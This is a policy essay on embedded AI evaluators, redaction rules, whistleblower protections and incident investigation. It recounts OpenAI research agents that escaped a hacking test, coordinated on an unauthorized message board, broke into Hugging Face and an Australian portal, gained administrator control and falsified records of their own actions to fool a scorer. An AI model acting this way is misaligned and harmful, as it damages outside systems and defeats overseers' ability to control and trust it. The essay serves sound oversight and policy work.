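Each of OpenAI's assessors has its own terms. The clearest accounts are the assessors' own, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds some detail to Reuters' account of Anthropic's terms.

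| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, and more if OpenAI agrees |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property | Whatever OpenAI declines to provide |
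| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | With staff whom OpenAI authorizes | With researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls the text, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only in narrow, preset categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
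| May the evaluator disclose the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous in the table, but they apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluator. Organizations in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR, in the top tier, has access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

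SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Details on this subject could help a terrorist, so Anthropic has good reason to check the text before publication. But a bad result here would also matter more to the public than almost any other, and Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing it. A right to remove dangerous details would have addressed the risk of misuse without giving the company a veto over the conclusion. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

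Excluding model architecture could also leave a serious gap. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and overseers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Evaluators who are barred from asking about the architecture could be slow to notice the change, and they would have trouble judging how far the problem would spread to later models.

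The six people also have a lot to read. Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Krell sells security services and offers no evidence about METR's work, but his point about capacity is fair, because even a team with full access has to choose what to read.

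### How OpenAI's terms work in practice

Apollo is examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. It is assessing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. OpenAI will supply code, training data, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it looks bad. Apollo has to trust OpenAI to keep that promise, because a company can nearly always find a security or intellectual property reason to withhold the same data.

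The most unusual clause bars Apollo from publishing anything based on what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement, which the terms call *attestation*, or Apollo establishes the same fact independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a week in October. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest to the outage or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If October lies outside the agreed period, Apollo may have no records to check, and it can then publish the outage only if OpenAI attests to it.

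OpenAI can refuse to confirm information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that it may then report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. If a monitor were down, for example, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Attestation is useful because engineers misremember things and repeat rumours. A signed statement from the company is also more useful than a remark over lunch, because the company can be held to it later. But attestation should not be a condition of publication. Apollo could instead publish the remark, marked as unconfirmed, with OpenAI's reply next to it.

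Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation. Its staff can read raw chains of thought and will work with at least one model otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees. Transluce must leave any results on such models out of the public report. This restriction is awkward because the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in was also unreleased. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. The committee could press the company to act on a bad result, but the public couldn't tell whether it had.

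METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.

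Goodfire hardly belongs in the same group. It studies how models work internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and welcomes it as such.

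OpenAI's new terms are still a clear improvement on its old ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit every publication for written approval. The contracts classed the output of unreleased models and their own terms as confidential, so a tester needed OpenAI's consent even to describe its restrictions. A year later, Apollo and Transluce published their restrictions before starting work.

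### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
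3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. The company may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a limited time.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with relevant employees. The only exceptions are for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

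Several signatories run organizations that sell or hope to provide such evaluations, so they have an interest in demanding generous terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less to gain from those terms.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the letter's standard for access, although that standard makes no exception for model architecture. Its preset redaction categories also appear to be consistent with the letter. It falls further short on the variety of evaluators, because only METR has the top tier of access. If METR's staff misjudge something, no other evaluator with the same access can challenge their judgment.

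OpenAI has the better record on variety because its three assessors examine different parts of the same problem. It falls well short on access because it approves which staff assessors may question and limits each assessment to agreed material. Its right to redact what Transluce publishes is also too broad, since it covers "other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator is there to see. The letter would allow redaction only for a few named interests.

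Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition for any voluntary scheme to meet, because a company can always decline to invite a frank evaluator back. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027 but hasn't settled the terms with OpenAI. So although it takes no payment, it has a reason to keep OpenAI's goodwill while it writes its first report. A law that entitled evaluators to return would remove that reason.

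Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance signed the letter. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fell short of the letter's minimum, and said so openly. An evaluator that must choose between partial access and none can reasonably accept partial access. But if the best evaluators all accept less than their stated minimum, a developer has little reason to offer more.

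### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access was not comparable. Mowshowitz says the same of the whole programme, though he praises the choice of assessors and points out that OpenAI ran it voluntarily. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

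Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' limited access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, where staff message one another. She values interviews because employees tell evaluators what they have missed. An auditor who reads only finished documents would see that a test was passed, but might miss messages in which two engineers worried that it was too easy.

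OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and ask OpenAI for a formal statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

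The lack of standards is a reason to begin with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the access had to be this narrow, since Anthropic had given METR much more a month earlier. OpenAI might have had security reasons for moving more slowly after a summer of break-ins by its own agents. Still, the programme it announced in November is not the one Altman promised. The early-2027 assessment, for which OpenAI and Transluce intend "broader and deeper" access, will be the first good test of whether the company means to provide what he promised.

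### When secrecy is justified

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a report from the public. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a model to help make a pathogen, publishing it would help anyone trying to make one. Describing an unrepaired security flaw would help attackers exploit it. A report might also reveal how a company trains its models, which competitors could use.

Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry secrets from one to another. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and even an honest evaluator can't forget a promising method she saw at one company when she moves to the other. Evaluators can use separate teams for different developers, and OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The danger is greatest for start-ups, because a large company has many secrets and can survive the loss of one,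 while a start-up may have raised all its money on a single idea. The start-up's evaluator may well have colleagues inside its biggest competitors.

A company can use the same power to suppress a finding by removing the evidence for it, even if the conclusion stays in the report. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model misled its monitors, and the company removes the transcripts as confidential. The company can then call the finding unsupported, and readers have to decide whom to believe. Reuters' sources described a harder case, in which the information a company considers its most valuable property is also the information that bears on the risk. Redacting that information damages the report just as much when the company acts in good faith.

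Redaction rules also don't cover evidence left out of a document, and readers may not notice such an omission as they would a blacked-out passage. In the February report that METR criticized, Anthropic made no specific redactions for METR to judge. It summarized the results of internal tests and the staff survey without publishing them, and METR did not examine whether leaving them out was appropriate.

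### Rules that would make redaction harder to abuse

Evaluators have already won the most useful right, the right to disclose that something is missing. Under both companies' arrangements, they may describe what kind of information the company removed and how the gap affects their conclusions. An entry might read: "The monitor missed 11 of 60 staged attacks. The company removed our description of the attacks on security grounds. We agree with the removal, and it does not affect our result." An evaluator who disagreed with the removal would say so. A company that redacts for bad reasons would build up a public record of disputed removals, which investors, customers and legislators could read.

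A closed list of permitted reasons for redaction strengthens that right. OpenAI's terms with Transluce let the company ask to remove something because it isn't public. A closed list would require the company to name the interest at stake, such as an unrepaired flaw or a customer's data, so that the evaluator can answer the specific claim. A deadline for requesting redactions, such as 14 days, would also stop the company from holding a report back until the model has been on sale for a quarter.

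Redactions could also expire. A clause in OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts makes most information no longer confidential after two years, except for trade secrets. A regulator could set the same limit for redactions, and a shorter one for security flaws, which no longer need to be hidden once engineers have repaired them.

When the two sides can't agree on redactions, a neutral reviewer could read both the full and the redacted text and decide whether each removal falls under a permitted reason. METR has done something similar for reports that Anthropic wrote on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR (2025) read one such report with and without the redactions and found the removals justified on balance. METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of the report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the removals against four criteria, including their scope.

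METR could not be the reviewer in a dispute about its own report. The reviewer might be a government official with a security clearance, a retired judge with a technical adviser, or a second evaluation organization bound by the same confidentiality agreement. Someone other than the company should assign the reviewer, because a reviewer the company picked and paid would have the same reasons to be lenient as an auditor who wants to keep a client.

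Even in a well-run system, some findings will be kept from the public, but somebody with authority over the company should still receive them. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A board can order changes, but its members may have approved the decision that the auditors criticize. A legislature could require the largest developers to give the regulator the full report, and could exempt that copy from disclosure under public-records laws. The company would then lose an important reason to fight over redactions, because they could still hide a fault from competitors and the press but not from the regulator.

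### The dismissed researchers

Auditors learn less from formal access if employees are afraid to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had worked on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

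OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking information to the press about a supposed new architecture that would make models harder to monitor, and they believe that all their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. They write that Korbak followed the policies in place during an unprecedented investigation, while the company was still working out the rules. They also write that Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported his work.

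Wang, by contrast, had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department left it in place. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, the letter says, told the executive within minutes.

The two accounts conflict most directly on whether the rules were clear. The answer depends on the wording of the policies in force over the summer and the investigation's findings, both of which OpenAI holds. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company can have good grounds for dismissing someone who mishandles secrets, and the researchers are not neutral about their own conduct. But whichever account is right, colleagues who don't know exactly what the rules allow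 will probably stay well within them.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR six weeks later, on narrower terms than METR had wanted, but the timing alone doesn't show that the dismissals affected its scope. The researchers also asked OpenAI to set out in writing how employees may work with outside safety organizations. This would burden the company very little and would protect both its secrets and its staff.

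### Who protects an employee who talks to an assessor?

The most relevant protection is in California's SB 53, which covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, as long as she has reasonable cause to believe it. But the law protects her only if she reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect her if she reports to a private assessor, even one who works in the developer's offices.

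Two older laws also don't name METR, Apollo or any other private evaluator as a protected recipient. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law to public bodies or to people inside the company with the authority to act. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach.

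An employee who talks to an assessor therefore depends mainly on the company's permission. Anthropic has given its staff a general invitation to share information with METR, which should make it difficult to punish someone for doing so. An OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list has no such protection when approaching Apollo. Boise State Public Radio reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the company would learn that someone had come forward before Apollo heard the information.

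These laws might not have helped the three dismissed researchers either. Their letter describes routine cooperation with outside groups and an email opened by mistake, not a report of danger to an official. Most of what an assessor needs to hear is similarly ordinary, such as which test the team didn't have time to run or which alarm everyone has learned to ignore. An employee may not think of sharing this as reporting a danger, and often there won't be one.

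Legislators could fix much of this by extending legal protection to employees who report to accredited assessors or truthfully answer their questions, whether or not the answers reveal a danger. They could also bar developers from requiring assessors to name the employees who approach them. Assessors would still owe the company confidentiality, so an engineer could warn one about a faulty monitor without giving the company's secrets to a competitor.

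## Making a developer explain a failure

If an employee tells an assessor that something went wrong, she can follow it up only if the records still exist and the company lets her see them. After an AI system fails, somebody has to notice, tell an authority and preserve the evidence. Outsiders can then investigate, publish an account of the causes and recommend changes. The developer can block nearly all of these steps, often without breaking any law.

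The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a hacking test, shows how well the process works.

### Noticing

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, although it didn't know whose AI agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's technical report says the company's own investigation began with a security alert on 19 July. Staff found the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company announced it on 21 July.

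OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and found that agents had reached the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

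These warnings failed without anyone needing to hide anything. The developer's own employees decide whether an alarm matters, and if they decide it doesn't, the process usually ends there. An outside victim may provide a second chance to catch the problem, as Hugging Face did, but if a model misbehaves only inside the company, there is no outside victim to complain.

### Telling an authority

Several laws, a bill and a European code set out when a developer must report an incident:

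| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Who receives the report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Anonymized annual summaries from 2027 |
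| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the office |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Any unauthorized access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, even if nobody is hurt; the same kind of deception | 72 hours; 24 hours to law enforcement if death or serious injury is imminent | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who ask to receive reports | Nothing automatically; anonymized totals go to Congress and the President each year from 2028 |
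| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the due date for a report depends on when the developer learns enough to start the 72-hour clock. If OpenAI knew enough on 20 July, its report would have been due on 23 July, two days after it told the public. If the discovery of 5 July was enough, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. An official who read that report in time might have asked why the hacking tests had already resumed.

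OpenAI's knowledge was also spread across teams. The team that saw the agents' messages in May was not the one running the response in July. The bill doesn't specify whether a developer "learns" something when one employee does or only when a manager connects what different employees know. The second reading would give companies a reason to keep their teams from sharing information.

OpenAI might not have owed California a report. Nobody was hurt, so most of the state's reporting categories don't apply. The agents did try to falsify records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether this counts as deceiving the developer. The FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" fits better because it requires no injury, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. Congress could add a category that a start-up would easily understand, such as any access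 by a model to an outsider's computer system without permission.

Two other bills would expand reporting to the government. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a program for reporting AI flaws, but reporting would be voluntary.

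A developer can also report an incident on time but explain little about it. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not itself require the report to give the causes. It requires the date, the reason the event counts as a critical incident, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the Under Secretary requires by regulation. Its ban on knowingly false statements covers the reports that accompany new models but not incident reports, although lying to a federal agency is generally a crime under other law.

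The EU code comes much closer to requiring an explanation. Signatories promise to provide updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. However, developers can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

None of these rules would guarantee the public a full account of any incident. Anonymity is meant to encourage honest reporting and protect secrets, but with so few frontier developers, a hospital choosing between two models would learn very little from an anonymous annual total. A regulator could name the company and publish a short account of each serious incident once the developer has fixed the security hole. It could still withhold the technical details.

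### Keeping the evidence

An airliner carries recorders built to survive a crash, but AI developers decide for themselves what to log and how long to keep it. After the discovery on 5 July, OpenAI preserved the storage of the compromised service before rebuilding it. It later locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the break-in. Investigators need a copy of the exact model to test why it behaved as it did.

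*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that most of the agents' transcripts lacked small parts, often because their virtual computers had reset. The transcripts also had no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told the investigators it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators made their own estimates.

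The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, leaving false records of what an agent had done in about 7% of the transcripts. Every example the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, can alter the records of its own actions, investigators need logs that the model cannot access, preferably with a second copy under someone else's control.

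The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, including weights and telemetry (automatic records of a system's operation), according to Rep. Lieu's office. But the bill's exception for structured testing would probably have excluded this break-in. The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting provisions do not require companies to preserve evidence.

Evidence can go missing even in aviation. After a door panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in January 2024, Boeing could find no record of the work in which its staff had removed the panel, and had recorded over the security video. A law could require AI developers to preserve the model and its logs as soon as an alarm prompts staff to investigate, before anybody knows whether it is serious. Storing one model costs very little compared with training it. Logs are bulkier, so the law might require a small developer to keep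 them for only 90 days unless an investigator asks for longer.

### Three investigators at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data, and they spent six days there in total.

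OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its planned repairs, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

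Within those limits, OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

That let the investigators test whether the evidence was complete. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check helps catch a developer that hands over only flattering logs, because the messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events.

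The Decoder lists the access that METR says a thorough investigation would need. The three had only some of it:

| What METR wants | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | One of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Complete transcripts or environments | Most of the relevant activity, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None |

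They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught them making mistakes and sometimes adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators found no deliberate lying but doubted that they would have detected it. A better-prepared investigation would use a model from another developer to check a sample of the same material.

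OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from its general scope and terms. It removed some background on how the research model was trained and used. The investigators said it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

### Two explanations of the same event

According to both reports, the agents' tasks were a main cause. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, many of which could not be solved by the permitted route. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found the message board, though they were supposed to work alone, and some 700 joined the attack. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the board.

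Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the exercises are faulty, compared with 22% for the ones that OpenAI's models had never solved. Both figures could be right if models had earlier obtained some answers by cheating. If so, OpenAI's count is too low, and the company would need to remove more than those 198 exercises.

The reports differ more clearly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said a primary driver was looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many already had the answer and believed they would fail unless they seemed to have found it honestly. OpenAI also describes this belief, so the accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance.

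The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If agents were stealing answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they already had the answers and wanted to disguise how they got them, hiding the answers would do little. OpenAI would need to let agents report that a task is impossible and stop rewarding them for a convincing fake.

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, published a third account. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had no control over Hugging Face's logs, so this account is a useful check on what happened there, but it can't show what happened during training.

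The public has only OpenAI's account of the training. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their environment during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. It also suspects that agents learned to communicate without permission because other exercises had taught them to work in teams. These claims are more believable because they are damaging for a company to admit. OpenAI also makes a more flattering claim, that its usual product settings can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. The outside investigators could not check any of these claims because training and safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation.

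Neither report properly explains why staff let the test continue on 27 June. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to examine how OpenAI responded. OpenAI's technical report describes the decision without giving reasons, and says only that the company is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses mainly on the missed warnings. An overseer able to demand an explanation could start by asking who decided to let the test continue, what they had seen and what the company's rules required them to do.

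OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, check key findings. OpenAI's technical report lists CrowdStrike among experts "retained to assist counsel". American courts often let a company keep such work confidential if its lawyers needed it for expected lawsuits. CrowdStrike's work may be excellent, but the public sees only what OpenAI chose to repeat. A law could require a separate factual report that the company cannot withhold as legal advice.

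### The Australian portal

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that Australia's social services agency uses the portal.

OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it found the evidence. By then, Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly and was looking for the attacker. The Australian government was told 10 to 40 days after OpenAI became aware, depending on when in August that was. Even if OpenAI found out on 31 August, a 72-hour rule would have required notice by 3 September.

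But the American rules might not have helped Australia. The access would probably not count as an incident under California's law, because nobody was hurt. It might count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, but the developer would report it to the US Commerce Department. The bill's incident-reporting provisions don't require a developer to tell the owner of the system its model entered. Congress could easily add that duty, with the same deadline. Victims need the information most, because they have to look for damage and change their passwords.

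The access also happened eight days before the period OpenAI had set for METR and Redwood, and the agreement ruled out asking whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could have done everything they agreed to and never found the access.

A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. Hearings have an advantage over voluntary disclosure because members of parliament choose the questions. A company that writes its own account can concentrate on what the agents did in June, but members can ask what the company was doing between its discovery in August and 10 September, who decided to wait, and whether other governments are still waiting. However, a hearing lasts only hours, and few legislators can tell whether a technical answer is complete. They would learn more if an independent investigator had already read the logs.

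### Subpoenas and the Federal Trade Commission

A company has less control over the terms of an investigation when the law requires it to answer. The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in the same week that the company published its report. Axios reported that other state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, opened a broader inquiry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC can order companies to file special reports about their business even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. When it does suspect a violation, it can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand.

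The FTC could use these powers to obtain the internal messages of 27 June, which METR and Redwood had no right to see. But it mainly investigates whether a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers, or restricted competition. It might compare OpenAI's public statements about security with what its engineers knew. It has less reason to spend months finding out why a model ignored its instructions.

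The threat of a lawsuit also makes companies cautious. Lawyers will review every answer, and an engineer who might have told METR that the alarms were badly designed will tell the FTC only what it asks. The FTC must keep much of what it collects confidential, so the public may learn little for a long time. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and its staff published their findings a year later.

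### How the transport accident board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It has five members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. It can subpoena evidence, and it determines the probable cause and publishes a report with recommendations. It can't regulate or fine anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules for aviation.

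The board lets the manufacturer take part because nobody else knows the aircraft as well. Boeing, for instance, can become a party to the investigation when one of its aircraft crashes. It must send people with technical knowledge and can't send lawyers or insurers. Its staff work under the board's lead investigator. Boeing may propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the report.

Parties to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation lose access to information if they break the rules. In June 2024 the board stopped giving Boeing non-public information from the door panel investigation because the company had discussed the case with reporters without permission. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood was nearly the reverse, since OpenAI was the company under investigation, yet it controlled the information and could remove it from their report.

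By law, nobody may use any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Suppose an engineer silenced an alarm because it had gone off falsely every night for a month. If the investigator could fine her employer, or a victim's lawyer could read the investigator's conclusions to a jury, the company would want her to say as little as possible. Because the board cannot fine the company and lawyers cannot use its report this way, the company has less to lose if she is honest, and the board may learn that the real fault was in the alarm.

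This protection is limited. Victims' lawyers can still use the investigators' factual records to prove their case, and prosecutors can bring charges on other evidence. The company therefore still has reasons to be careful, but fewer than it would have with the FTC.

Keeping the investigator separate from the regulator also lets the board criticize the FAA. If the FAA alone had investigated the 737 MAX crashes, it would have had to judge its own decision to delegate so much of the certification to Boeing.

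### An accident board for AI

The NTSB's approach fits AI well in some ways. AI investigators also need the maker's knowledge, and under the same rules they could use it without letting the maker write the report. A developer would join an investigation only if its own system was involved, so an incumbent couldn't demand to take part when a newcomer's model fails. Because the AI board couldn't license models or set rules, companies would gain less from capturing it. AI investigators might even have an advantage over the NTSB, since they can rerun a preserved model under slightly different conditions, while the NTSB can't refly a wrecked aircraft.

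An AI board would differ from the NTSB in two large ways. A developer may be the only one to know about an AI failure, whereas people see a plane crash, so the board would depend on strong duties to report incidents and preserve evidence. The NTSB can also send its recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into rules, but no American agency has a comparable role for frontier AI.

Members of Congress proposed two boards in 2026. The one in Sen. Ed Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act more closely resembles the NTSB. The President would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation. The board would have subpoena power but no regulatory power, and it would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It could also examine near-misses, and a voluntary system would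 collect anonymized reports of them. Such a board could learn from events like the 27 June alarm before anyone outside gets hurt.

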